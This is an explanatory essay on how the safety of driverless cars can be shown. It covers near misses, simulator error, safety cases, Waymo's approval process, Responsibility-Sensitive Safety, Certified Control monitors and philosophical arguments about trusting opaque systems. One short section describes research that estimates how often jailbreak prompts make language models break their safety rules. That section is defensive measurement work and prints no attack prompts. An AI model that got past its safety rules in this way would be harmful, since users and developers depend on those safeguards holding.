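Equal division works better than random testing when the fault is in an unusual situation, and worse when it is in a common one. In this example, the fault in the common situation is also ten times as dangerous, because it causes a failure once in 1,000 drives rather than once in 10,000.

### Near misses

A near miss is an encounter that almost becomes a crash. Near misses are much more common than crashes, so it takes less testing to observe them. Engineers identify them with measures such as time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. Another measure is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. Autoware never hit the pedestrian in 150 runs at the marked crossing, so a collision count would not show the six runs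 in which it drove across less than a second after the pedestrian had cleared its path.

To get from near misses to crashes, analysts can use extreme-value statistics, which hydrologists use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. The analyst records the smallest time to collision in each encounter and keeps those below some limit u, such as one second. A crash is an encounter in which the time falls to zero. Under a standard model, the chance that an encounter below the limit is a crash is

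(1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ measures how far below the limit these encounters typically fall, and ξ describes how quickly the more extreme ones thin out. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−u/σ).

Suppose a fleet has 400 encounters below one second in a million miles, and σ is 0.1 seconds. The model predicts one crash in 55 million miles if ξ is zero, and one in 2.6 million miles if ξ is 0.1. If ξ is −0.1, it predicts that crashes are impossible. With 400 encounters, the 95% interval for ξ extends about 0.1 in each direction, so all three predictions fit the data. Near misses alone can't show which is right, because the model has to extrapolate far beyond any recorded encounter.

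Near misses and crashes may also have different causes. Suppose most of the fleet's near misses happen because the car brakes a little late for vehicles it has seen, but it also occasionally fails to see a vehicle at all. If this second failure causes one crash every 5 million miles and ten near misses for every crash, a million miles would include about two near misses of this kind and 400 of the other. The 400 would determine the shape of the curve, and the predicted rate of one crash in 55 million miles would be too low by a factor of about 12.

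In the truck study's 300 runs with diffusion-based sampling, Warner and colleagues counted nine collisions. In four, the truck would have needed to brake harder than it physically could. In the other five, it could have stopped in time, but its planner didn't respond adequately. An analyst who looked only for extreme braking demands would have missed these five. Time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds in all nine collisions and in ten runs without one, so the choice of measure strongly affects which runs an analyst flags.

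Near misses are good evidence that something is wrong, and engineers can fix the cause before anyone is hurt. A low number of near misses is much weaker evidence that crashes will be rare, because the fleet may still have a kind of failure that gives little warning.

### Waymo's reconstructed fatal crashes

Waymo's driving record is still too short for studying deaths, so the company has also used simulation. In a study published in 2021, its researchers reconstructed 72 fatal crashes involving human drivers around Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, then simulated them with Waymo's software in control of one of the vehicles. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

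In these crashes a human driver failed, so reconstructing them can show which human mistakes the software would avoid but reveals little about mistakes that only the software would make. Suppose human drivers have 100 fatal crashes over some distance and the software would avoid 90 of them. If it also causes 5 that a human would have avoided, the total falls to 15. If it causes 90, the total stays at 100. The reconstructions help to estimate how many crashes the software would avoid, but estimating how many it would cause requires other tests or driving.

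The results also depend on details that crash records rarely contain, such as each vehicle's exact path and how its driver would have reacted if the other car had behaved differently. Waymo's researchers had to model these details, and they were testing their own company's software.

### Errors in the simulator and the assumed frequencies

All the estimates in this section assume that the simulated car fails as often as the real one would in the same situation, and that the testers know how often each situation occurs. In the cut-in example, the estimate was one crash in 100,000 drives. The table shows the true rate if either assumption, or both, were wrong:

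| True frequency of close cut-ins | True chance of a crash in each | True crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| One drive in 10,000 (as assumed) | 10% (as simulated) | One in 100,000 |
| One drive in 2,000 | 10% | One in 20,000 |
| One drive in 10,000 | 30% | One in 33,000 |
| One drive in 2,000 | 30% | One in 6,700 |

More simulation would make the estimate of one in 100,000 more precise without revealing any of these errors. The estimate leaves out any hazard that nobody put into the simulator, even if that hazard causes failures on the road.

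Companies can check the frequencies fairly easily with a fleet on the road. If one close cut-in happens per 10,000 drives, counting 100 of them takes about a million drives, or two weeks of service for a fleet as large as Waymo's. Checking the chance of a crash in the same way would take 10 million drives and 100 real crashes. Companies can compare braking distances, sensor readings and near misses with the simulator's, but they can't directly check the chance of a crash, which is what they most want to know.

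Zhao and colleagues work through an example of such a check. Engineers find 17 near misses in 500 real situations, a rate of 3.4%, and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, a rate of 2.25%. They want 95% confidence that the two rates agree to within 2 percentage points, but they get only 83%. Doubling the number of simulations raises this to 91%. After they improve the simulator, it gives a rate of 2.9% and passes the check. They then run 50,000 simulations and get a rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval of 2.69% to 2.98%.

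That narrow interval describes the simulator. The 500 real situations are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1.8% to 5%, and the 3.4% observed on the road is outside the simulator's interval. The agreed tolerance of 2 percentage points is more than half the rate the engineers are trying to estimate. Adjusting the simulator until it matches one small sample may also reproduce that sample's random variation, so the final check should use new data.

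The check is almost useless for crashes. If the car has no crashes in 500 real situations, its crash rate could be anything up to about 0.6%, so a simulator would pass whether it predicted one crash in 1,000 situations or one in a billion. Zhao and colleagues conclude that engineers also need evidence about how well the simulator models physics and how carefully its developers built it. They add that two similar failure rates can come from very different failures, and that a danger missing from the simulator matters much more than a simulated danger that never occurs in reality.

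Human drivers in the Michigan simulator crash 2.93 times per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's records. Liu and colleagues gave each simulated driver a chance of briefly overlooking a nearby vehicle, then adjusted the rates of different human errors until the mix of crash types resembled the real one. Because they tuned the simulator to crash statistics, its agreement with those statistics is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. The comparison also covers crashes between human drivers, who may behave differently around a driverless car.

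Liu and colleagues also bypassed Autoware's perception and gave it the exact position of every vehicle, so the test could find bad decisions but not a failure to detect a pedestrian. They did the same when they drove a real car with Autoware around a test track among virtual vehicles. That tested the car's physical steering and braking, but not its sensors. They name realistic sensor data and human behaviour as the two main gaps between their simulations and the road.

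Warner and colleagues did model sensor errors, but they based the size of the errors on a performance requirement instead of measuring a real sensor. They argue that this is cautious, because a sensor that meets the requirement should make errors no larger than the simulated ones. But the duration of an error matters as well as its size. Suppose a sensor has a 2.3% chance of placing a vehicle more than two standard deviations too far to the left. The chance of this happening ten times in a row is about 4 in 10¹⁷ if the readings are independent, but 2.3% if one cause, such as a misaligned camera, affects all ten. A search that treated the readings as independent would therefore assign a negligible probability to a fairly common fault.

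### Rare harmful outputs of language models

Developers of language models face a similar problem, because a harmful answer too rare to appear in a test of thousands of prompts may appear regularly among millions of users. Wang and colleagues describe two earlier approaches. Wu and Hilton used importance sampling to estimate how often a model produces one particular token (a word or part of a word) on a fixed mix of prompts. Jones and colleagues used extreme-value statistics to predict how the risk grows as people send more queries. Like predictions based on near misses, such predictions depend on the observed pattern continuing beyond the tests.

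Wang and colleagues adapted subset simulation to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its safety rules. Jailbreaks have no obvious measure of closeness to failure like the gap between two vehicles, so the researchers used the internal activity of Llama Guard, a model that screens conversations for harmful content. They scored each conversation by how closely this activity resembled Llama Guard's activity on known jailbreaks.

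A high score does not always mean a jailbreak, so they corrected the result using conversations that had already been labelled:

jailbreak rate = rate of high scores × (share of high scores that are jailbreaks ÷ share of jailbreaks with high scores)

For example, if one conversation in 1,000 has a high score, 80% of those are jailbreaks, and half of all jailbreaks have high scores, the jailbreak rate is 0.001 × 0.8 ÷ 0.5, or 1.6 in 1,000.

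When at least one user in 1,000 was an attacker, the estimates differed from reference values by 2.6% on average. But the reference values were uncertain by about 28%, so the true error may be much larger. The method did about as well on a second style of attack, but only after the researchers recalculated the correction with labelled examples of that style. It might therefore be wrong about a style of attack that nobody has seen yet.

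The researchers also had to assume what share of users are attackers, which plays the same role as the frequency of close cut-ins in a driving test. If almost all jailbreaks come from attackers and the true share of attackers is ten times the assumed share, the true jailbreak rate will be about ten times the estimate.

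## What safety cases and formal design models add

Engineers need evidence from outside a simulator to show that it resembles the road. A safety case combines different kinds of evidence in one written argument. Engineers can also design a car so that part of its safety follows from a mathematical proof.

### A fragment of a safety case

Suppose a company claims that its taxis wrongly pass fewer than one in 1,000 school buses that have stopped with their signals on. Its engineers argue that this can happen in only three ways. The taxi may fail to recognise the stopped bus, it may recognise the bus and drive on anyway, or it may ask a remote agent and get the wrong answer. The claim is true if the chances of these add up to less than 10 in 10,000, so the engineers collect evidence about each:

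| How the taxi could pass the bus | Evidence | Upper bound on the chance per bus |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't recognise the stopped bus | No misses in 6,000 recorded encounters | 5 in 10,000 |
| It recognises the bus but drives on | No failures in 30,000 simulated encounters | 1 in 10,000 |
| A remote agent gives the wrong answer | Taxis ask about 1% of buses, and agents got 100 test questions right | 3 in 10,000 |

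The bounds come from the rule of three and add up to 9 in 10,000, just inside the limit. Each has 95% confidence, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 15%.

Suppose a reviewer learns that the agents' test questions used clear daytime pictures, whereas taxis mostly ask for help when the view is poor. Safety engineers call such a doubt a defeater because it would undermine the argument if it were correct. If agents get 20% of real questions wrong, they cause a taxi to pass 20 in every 10,000 buses, which is twice the limit for all three causes together. The company would have to improve the agents' answers or program its taxis to wait whenever they might be facing a school bus. Better evidence about how well the taxi recognises buses would not help. The Waymo car that passed a bus in Austin in January 2026 had stopped correctly and then received a wrong answer.

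Jackson's *A Direct Path To Dependable Software* sets three conditions for such an argument. An outside certifier must be able to check it with much less effort than it took to build. Whoever builds it must state every assumption they don't justify, and must not conclude more than the evidence supports. The school-bus case fails the second condition because nobody wrote down the assumption that test questions resemble real ones.

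Engineers in other fields already trust arguments of this kind. As Jackson, Richmond and colleagues point out in *Certified Control* (2021), nobody tests a new skyscraper by trying to knock it down. People trust it because engineers have analysed how it will withstand the forces they expect. A British government standard requires safety cases for critical systems such as nuclear power plants.

### What UL 4600 requires

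UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety cases of vehicles that operate without human supervision. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes the third edition, which added examples about lorries. A developer's safety case must address many topics, including risk analysis, the design process, testing, data quality and the vehicle's whole life cycle. It must also cover outside services that affect safety, such as a taxi company's remote agents.

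For many topics, the standard lists prompts to remind engineers of things they might overlook. Its ANSI catalogue entry, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), describes these lists as incomplete and the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

According to UL, its UL 4600 standard doesn't set an acceptable level of risk or a pass mark for driving performance. Koopman and Widen note that the people who write the safety case must define what "safe" means, although the standard strongly recommends adding up the risks from all hazards. One company could therefore aim to match the average human driver and another to be ten times safer, and both could meet the standard.

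An independent assessor must review the safety case, but can work for the same company. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, written unofficially by a principal contributor to the standard, explains that the assessor mainly checks whether the case is complete and whether each claim can be traced to its evidence. Experts within the development team assess the technical details. The company doesn't have to show the case to outsiders, and the assessor's report states how far the case meets the standard without revealing its contents. Passengers told that a taxi conforms to UL 4600 therefore know that someone has checked the company's argument for gaps, but they don't know how often the taxi is likely to crash.

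### Waymo's safety case and its crash record

Waymo's safety case starts from the aim of "absence of unreasonable risk", the usual definition of safety in car standards. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) divides the hazards into those from the car's hardware and computing, from its driving, and from running the service, such as mistakes in remote assistance.

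*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve criteria that Waymo's managers review before releasing new software. For one criterion, engineers predict the software's crash rate from simulations and earlier driving, and compare it with a human benchmark. For another, they simulate dangerous manoeuvres by other road users and compare the car's response with that of a model driver who is sober and watching the road. They also examine the situations most likely to cause severe injuries and track how quickly they are discovering new ones. Other criteria cover traffic laws, blocked traffic, cybersecurity and whether staff have dealt with known bugs.

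At Waymo, a specialist reports on each of the twelve criteria, a committee of senior managers makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides. The board can accept, reject or limit a release. For example, it can approve the software for a few cars first, cap the fleet's mileage, or allow fewer miles in a city with less predictable rain. Waymo doesn't combine the twelve results into one failure rate, because Favarò and colleagues believe nobody can yet add up the risks from so many different sources.

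The safety case explains why these criteria and methods are reasonable, and preparing it includes checking that staff apply them as intended. It is therefore largely an argument for the process Waymo uses to approve software, and each new version depends on that process working again.

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) notes that Waymo calls its crash record "retrospective validation" and also uses it to defend its claim that the risk is reasonable. The record can be used to test the approval process because Waymo makes its predictions before the cars drive the miles.

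This test is much better at catching errors about common crashes than about serious ones. Suppose Waymo predicted that a new version would have one serious crash per 90 million miles. If the prediction were right, there would be only a 2% chance of three or more serious crashes in the next 50 million miles, so three would be a clear warning. But a version with five times the predicted rate would still have a 47% chance of having fewer than three.

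Waymo (2025) also announced in November that the testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme. The auditors read its policies, interviewed staff and found that it followed industry guidance and ISO 15026-2, an international standard for such cases. This is good evidence that Waymo manages its safety case carefully, but faulty software can still get through a careful process. Three months before the announcement, Waymo released the update that led its cars to pass stopped school buses.

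### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Some engineers want to rely on formal proof instead of test mileage. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argue that society will accept driverless cars only if they are about a thousand times safer than human drivers. They take the human rate to be one fatal accident per million hours, so their target is one per billion hours. At 30 miles per hour, a billion hours is 30 billion miles, and by the rule of three, a company would need to drive three times that distance without a fatal accident to be 95% confident that its cars met the target. It would have to repeat the test after even a one-line change to the planning software.

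The requirement is billions of miles because the target is a thousandfold improvement. Showing that a fleet matches human drivers takes far less driving. But the objection about software changes applies to any target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked for the driving-technology company Mobileye, add that simulation doesn't avoid the problem. A simulator may predict one version's crashes accurately and still be wrong about the next, if the new version behaves oddly and confuses human drivers in a way nobody has modelled.

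Their alternative is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, a set of mathematical rules for driving. No car can guarantee that it will never be in a crash, since on a busy motorway the surrounding vehicles could all swerve into it. The rules are instead meant to ensure that the car never causes one. They turn the legal duty to take reasonable care into five principles:

- Do not hit someone from behind.
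- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not insist on having right of way.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

For a car following another vehicle in the same lane, the smallest safe distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

where v is the car's speed, u is the speed of the vehicle in front and ρ is the car's response time. The car may accelerate at up to a while it responds, and then brakes at b or harder. The vehicle in front brakes at no more than B. The first two terms give the distance the car covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance. The last subtracts the braking distance of the vehicle in front. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

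Suppose two vehicles are both travelling at 20 metres per second, about 45 miles per hour. The car behind takes half a second to respond, accelerates at up to 2 metres per second squared (m/s²) during that time, and then brakes at 5 m/s² or more. The vehicle in front brakes at up to 8 m/s². The safe distance is then 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25, or about 29 metres.

Whenever the gap falls below the safe distance, the car must respond within half a second and then brake until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Because the formula allows for the hardest braking by the vehicle in front, the gap cannot reach zero while the car is responding. The same reasoning applies each time the gap becomes too small, so the proof covers a journey of any length. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the approach to lane changes, junctions and pedestrians. If every road user kept to the rules and the assumptions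 held, there would be no accidents.

The safe distance depends heavily on those assumptions:

| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 29 metres |
| The vehicle in front brakes at 10 m/s² | 34 metres |
| The vehicle in front is travelling at 15 metres per second | 40 metres |
| The car can brake at only 4 m/s² | 40 metres |
| The car takes a full second to respond | 44 metres |
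| The vehicle in front could stop instantly | 54 metres |

If the car keeps a gap of 29 metres and the vehicle in front brakes at 10 m/s², it could follow the rules exactly and still hit that vehicle at about 16 miles per hour. Engineers could guard against this by assuming that other vehicles can stop instantly, but traffic could not flow normally if every car left the gap this requires. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should choose the assumed values, because they determine what drivers may reasonably expect of one another.

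The proof also assumes that the car knows the distance and speed of the vehicle in front. If the car fails to recognise a lorry lying across the road, it won't apply the formula to that lorry. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose that at least two independent sensing systems should be able to detect every object. They say engineers could then show that the car meets the target of one fatal accident per billion hours with only about 100,000 hours of recorded driving.

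The rule of three shows how such a large saving is possible. If each sensing system makes no dangerous error in 100,000 hours, its error rate is probably below 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. If the systems fail independently, the probability that both fail in the same hour is below 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target. But if one system fails in 1 of every 100 hours in which the other fails, the bound rises to 3 × 10⁻⁷, 300 times the target. The guarantee therefore relies on the same assumption of independence that Knight and Leveson's experiment contradicted for software.

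Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is most useful for checking a car's decisions about other road users, because engineers can test or prove whether those decisions follow its precise rules. It helps much less with hazards outside those rules, such as a flooded road, which a car could drive into while keeping a safe distance from every other vehicle.

### Runtime monitors and Certified Control

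A runtime monitor checks the actions that a complex system proposes and can block them. If the monitor alone can prevent a collision, engineers can focus on proving the monitor correct instead of all the driving software. The Boeing 777 similarly runs a complex flight controller alongside a simpler one, based on the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

Proving even a small program correct takes a lot of work. Jackson and colleagues give the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, with about 10,000 lines of code. Its proof took about 200,000 lines and 25 to 30 person-years. A driverless car has far more software, and much of it learns from examples, so nobody can say exactly what it should do.

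A simple monitor is hard to design for a car, because the difficult part of driving is often recognising what is on the road. Jackson and colleagues argue that a conventional monitor can't be simple enough to prove correct while also avoiding needless braking and catching real dangers. In a snowstorm, for example, lidar beams bounce off snowflakes. If the monitor brakes whenever a few beams hit something nearby, the car will keep stopping for snow, but if it waits until most beams are blocked, the car may hit a motorcycle. Software that reliably distinguishes snow from motorcycles is probably too complex to prove correct. RSS has the same problem because it relies on the car's full perception software.

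Certified Control, their proposed solution, makes the main driving software supply evidence for each action:

1. The main software proposes an action, such as continuing at the current speed.
2. It selects sensor readings that show the action is safe and puts them in a certificate. Each sensor signs its readings digitally, so the software can't invent or alter them.
3. The monitor checks the signatures and tests whether the readings support the action.
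4. If they do, the car carries out the action. Otherwise, the monitor blocks it or substitutes a safer one.

A lidar reading is direct evidence that the line between the sensor and the point that reflected the beam is clear. Suppose the car's path is 2 metres wide and 1.6 metres high. A grid of 99 readings, 20 centimetres apart, could show that the path contains no upright square object wider than 20 centimetres, since any such object would block at least one beam. In light snow, the main software can search thousands of readings for enough beams that passed between the flakes. If a motorcycle is in the way, no selection of genuine readings can fill the grid. The selected readings are simple to check, even if finding them takes complex software.

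Jackson and colleagues implemented the lidar version on a race car and used a formal proof to check it. This is good evidence that the design is feasible, but the proof relies on the assumption that the sensors, brakes and steering work properly. A misaligned lidar, for example, could sign readings that point in the wrong direction. A clear path also doesn't show that a child on the pavement will stay there, so a monitor for city driving would need further rules about what people might do next.

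### Whether design evidence fills the gap left by testing

A proof applies to the real car only as far as its assumptions are true. Jackson describes an Airbus A320 that landed on a wet runway in Warsaw in 1993. The designers had wanted to stop pilots from using reverse thrust in the air, so the software disabled it until sensors detected that the wheels were turning. But the wheels slid on the water without turning, so the pilots couldn't use reverse thrust when they needed it, and the aircraft overran the runway. The software had met its specification, so proving that it did would not have prevented the overrun. Jackson thinks the designers might have noticed the mistake if they had written the requirement in terms of the aircraft being on the ground.

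Engineers can often check an assumption they have written down much more easily than they can measure a rate of fatal crashes. Suppose that once in every 100,000 miles, a vehicle in front of one of a company's taxis brakes harder than RSS assumes. A fleet that drives 50 million miles a quarter would record about 500 cases in its first three months, and engineers could correct the assumption before anyone died. Waymo monitors its cars for new risks and says that it can suspend all or part of its service if it finds one. Such checks don't help with assumptions that engineers never noticed making, like the one at Warsaw that an aircraft on the ground has turning wheels.

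A second objection is that Jackson found no convincing evidence that following any particular engineering practice was enough to establish that software was reliable. For example, he notes that studies had yet to confirm the benefits of a costly form of testing required for aircraft software. American regulators had also certified a radiation therapy machine that gave patients in Panama fatal overdoses in 2001. An assessor who uses a company's good engineering practice to justify a prior therefore has little data for choosing its value.

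A company could begin to collect such data by comparing its predictions with what happens after each release. If 20 releases in a row performed at least as well as predicted, the company could be 95% confident that the chance of the next one falling short was below about 14%, assuming the releases were comparable and independent. This would be useful evidence about common crashes but much weaker evidence about deaths.

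The hardest problem may be that the people who write a safety case usually work for the company that wants to release the car. They can select favourable evidence and stop looking for flaws once the argument seems convincing. Favarò and colleagues (2023), citing the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, acknowledge that safety cases are naturally prone to this.

At Waymo, the people who write the safety case are independent of the staff who developed and run its safety methods, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. The company also sets its targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to move them after seeing the results. In a 2025 paper, Favarò and colleagues at Waymo report that a single event has sometimes been enough to block a release.

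These precautions make bias less likely, but outsiders can't easily tell how well they work. Waymo (2025) leaves out the company's numerical targets, arguing that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. It also says that companies have no consensus on how to show that a car is ready for release. Liu and colleagues complain that companies disclose little about their tests, and propose that outside testers examine each car's driving without needing to know how it works. Such testers could find a fault that the company's own argument had missed. They would still be unlikely to observe rare failures, so they would be most useful alongside reviewers with access to the design.

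Design evidence can therefore make up for some of the limits of testing. It is most convincing where engineers can prove a simple component correct and check the proof's assumptions on the road. It is weaker for perception and for hazards nobody has thought of, where testing is also least effective.

### What regulators required by late 2026

The United Nations rules approved in June 2026 rely heavily on argument before release, when a manufacturer presents its safety case and supporting tests. The cars' performance record matters more after release, when the manufacturer has to report it. Manufacturers could not yet get approval under the draft regulation because it was still awaiting adoption.

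Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set out safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is higher than Waymo's benchmark, which uses the average driver. The Act doesn't specify how many miles a vehicle must drive before approval. Once vehicles are on the road, the government must monitor whether their performance is consistent with the principles, so their driving record serves as a check on the decision to approve them. The government said in 2025 that it planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

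California divides the regulation of driverless cars between two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides where and in what conditions a company may operate them. In November 2025, it allowed Waymo to expand into more of the state, including San Diego and Sacramento, and to use a new type of vehicle there. The Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, requires a written plan for keeping passengers safe. A company must update this plan if it intends to make operational changes that would materially affect the plan, as Waymo did after winning approval for the expansion. A company with a poor record can quickly lose its permission even if nobody has been hurt, as happened to Waymo when the Department of Motor Vehicles barred it from freeways.

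## Whether reliable performance can justify trust without a design theory

Passengers who have never seen a company's safety case may still trust its taxis because they seldom crash. These passengers have no design theory, an explicit account of why a system's construction should make it behave safely. The engineers have only part of one, since nobody can say exactly what a neural network has learned about pedestrians. Philosophers disagree about whether good performance can justify trust without a complete design theory. Most of their debate concerns medical software, but the arguments also apply to cars.

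Trust here means relying on a system for good reasons. Philosophers have traditionally required more, as *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Devitt, 2018) explains. People rely on a shelf to hold their books, but they don't trust it as they would a friend, who can apologise for letting them down.

People can know more or less about a design:

- No design knowledge: they have only the number of failures and the exposure.
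- Knowledge of scope: they know enough to say where the record applies. For example, they know that a car finds obstacles with lidar, so heavy snow could change its failure rate but a new coat of paint on its doors could not.
- A full account of the mechanism: they can explain why the system produces each output and work out what it would do in new conditions.

### The argument from medicine

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors already rely on treatments nobody can explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being sure why it helps. His argument has four premises:

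1. Good tests can show that a treatment works before anyone knows why.
2. Where people understand causes poorly, such tests are more reliable than theories.
3. Medicine is a field of this kind, and doctors' own judgement is often as hard to inspect as a neural network.
4. Choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to explain harms patients.

Therefore doctors may rely on unexplained software for a task if tests have shown that it does that task better than the alternatives.

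Medical history supports the second premise. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. They developed cancer and died at higher rates than the comparison group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although researchers usually had a theory of why each should work.

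These failures show that a plausible theory is weak evidence without tests. Trials still depend partly on theory, however, because the people who design them use what they know of biology to choose the doses, patients and outcomes. London also accepts that explanation is a reasonable demand in fields such as bridge-building, where engineers understand the causes well. Driverless cars have something in common with both medicine and bridge-building, because engineers understand the cars' brakes much better than their perception.

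One of London's examples shows how much his argument depends on knowing where a system's record applies. A neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which kept many of them alive. London points out that the prediction was correct for patients who received the usual treatment. But it would have been dangerously wrong as a guide to who could safely go without intensive care. Someone had to know why patients with asthma did well to see this, because the network's record of accurate predictions would not have revealed it.

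London therefore wants regulators to restrict each system to the exact task on which testers have measured its accuracy. He also recommends using varied test data, searching for conditions in which accuracy breaks down, comparing the system with current practice in trials, and retesting it as conditions change. His argument requires people to know where the test results apply, but not to have a full account of how the system works.

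Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, replies that doctors who cannot explain their decisions give worse and less respectful care, even if the software is reliable. He would allow its use only for patients in desperate need, or as a "co-pilot" whose accuracy the doctor can confirm independently. The objection about explanation matters less for driverless taxis, because few passengers want an explanation of every turn. The requirement for independent confirmation matters more, because nobody confirms each braking decision before the car acts on it.

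*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the debate, similarly finds a compelling case against black-box algorithms that act autonomously, but not against all medical software that lacks an explanation. Medicine therefore offers the least support for unexplained systems that, like driverless taxis, act without a human check.

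### Computational reliabilism

In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) defend trust in computer simulations that take more steps than any person could check. They build on reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. In one of Goldman's examples, a good cup of espresso makes a good cup tomorrow more likely if the machine is reliable, but not if an unreliable machine made it by luck. Durán and Formanek's version, computational reliabilism, holds that researchers are justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable.

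Goldman's theory doesn't require anyone to know that the process is reliable. That would be little use to a regulator, who can't approve a car merely because it might happen to be safe. Durán and Formanek add that people who call a method reliable must be able to give reasons, and they list four sources of such reasons. Most of these involve some knowledge of the design:

| Source of reasons | What people examine | Design knowledge involved |
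|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Whether the program solves its equations correctly, and whether its results match measurements | Verification requires knowledge of the equations and code |
| Robustness analysis | Whether models with different structures give the same result | People must know how the structures differ |
| History of implementations | How well the same techniques have worked before | People must judge which earlier uses were similar |
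| Expert knowledge | Whether the assumptions are sound and the results plausible | Experts must understand the theory behind the model |

Only the comparison with measurements and the count of earlier successes could begin without knowledge of the system's design, and applying either to a new case requires knowing which cases it covers. Computational reliabilism is therefore a defence of trusting a system without following every step it takes, and it gives much less support to trusting a system known only by its record.

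Nobody can follow the trillions of calculations in a weather model, but meteorologists know which physical equations it solves. A neural network that recognises pedestrians is not built on comparable equations about people and streets. Engineers know how they trained it, but not which features of a pedestrian it relies on.

Robustness analysis can also fail when the models being compared share a mistake. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of individual people and the other of populations linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although the second had 5% to 10% more of the population infected. But researchers had given both the same starting conditions, so a mistake in those could have skewed both results, just as a shared difficulty made Knight and Leveson's separately written programs fail together.

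Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extend the argument to medicine with an imaginary program that calculates chemotherapy doses. They argue that hospital staff are justified in believing a dose is right if a reliable program produced it. They add that reliability depends on the setting, and say that IBM's Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital.

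Some defenders of opaque software say their view doesn't require transparency, but they also call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that a black-box algorithm is reliable. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) asked how the two claims fit together. If the second claim is right, even these defenders need some insight into how the software works to establish that it is reliable.

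### Russell's chicken

Bertrand Russell described a chicken whose owner feeds it every day and finally wrings its neck. On the last morning, the chicken has its longest record of being fed. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, t₀ / (t₀ + t), a chicken fed for 100 days should be 99% confident of being fed the next day.

The formula assumes a constant chance of failure, but the chicken's owner always meant to kill it once it was big enough. Past success supports a prediction only if there is reason to think its causes will persist, and the chicken didn't know why it was being fed. A fleet's record can mislead in the same way. For example, the cars may have avoided crashes because their operator kept them off difficult roads, where it now plans to send them.

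Design theories rely on the past, just as track records do. Engineers expect brakes to stop a car tomorrow because friction has always worked before, and David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that no amount of experience can prove that the future will resemble the past. The problem of induction is therefore not by itself a reason to prefer theories to records. The advantage of a theory is that engineers can use it to identify what has to stay the same. For example, engineers who know that brakes depend on their pads can measure the pads before the brakes fail.

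The defender can also point out that the chicken could have predicted its death without a theory of farming, because records of earlier flocks would have shown that owners kill nearly all chickens at about that size. A broader record can therefore replace some design knowledge if the earlier cases are similar enough. Driverless taxis have few such cases, because companies have run large fleets for only a few years and have changed the software repeatedly in that time.

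### Rival accounts of what a system has learned

A system's performance record can also fail to show what the system has learned. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) discusses a well-known example in which a program meant to tell huskies from wolves relied on the snow in the background. Suppose every wolf in a test of 1,000 photographs stands in snow and every husky stands on grass. A program that recognises the animals and one that recognises snow would both get every answer right.

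Both accounts predict the record equally well, so the record does not change the odds between them. Another 100,000 photographs of the same kind would not help, but ten photographs of huskies in snow would probably show which account is correct. A tester would think to take those only after suspecting that the background matters.

Driving records can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose a taxi should stop for school buses with flashing lights, but has instead learned to stop when the cars around it stop. If other drivers stop for 99% of these buses, a record of 6,000 encounters includes about 60 in which they don't. The taxi would pass all 60 buses, yet its overall success rate would still be 99%. An analyst who knew to separate those 60 encounters from the rest would see the fault immediately.

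Programs that explain a neural network's outputs could suggest where testers should look, for instance by highlighting the parts of an image that affected the answer. Durán and Jongsma object that such a program can be as opaque as the network it explains. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, in the Hastings Center Report, answers that even approximate explanations can improve people's working understanding of a system and make teams of doctors and software more accurate. Testers can also check an explanation. If it highlights snow in an image, they can replace the snow with grass and see whether the answer changes.

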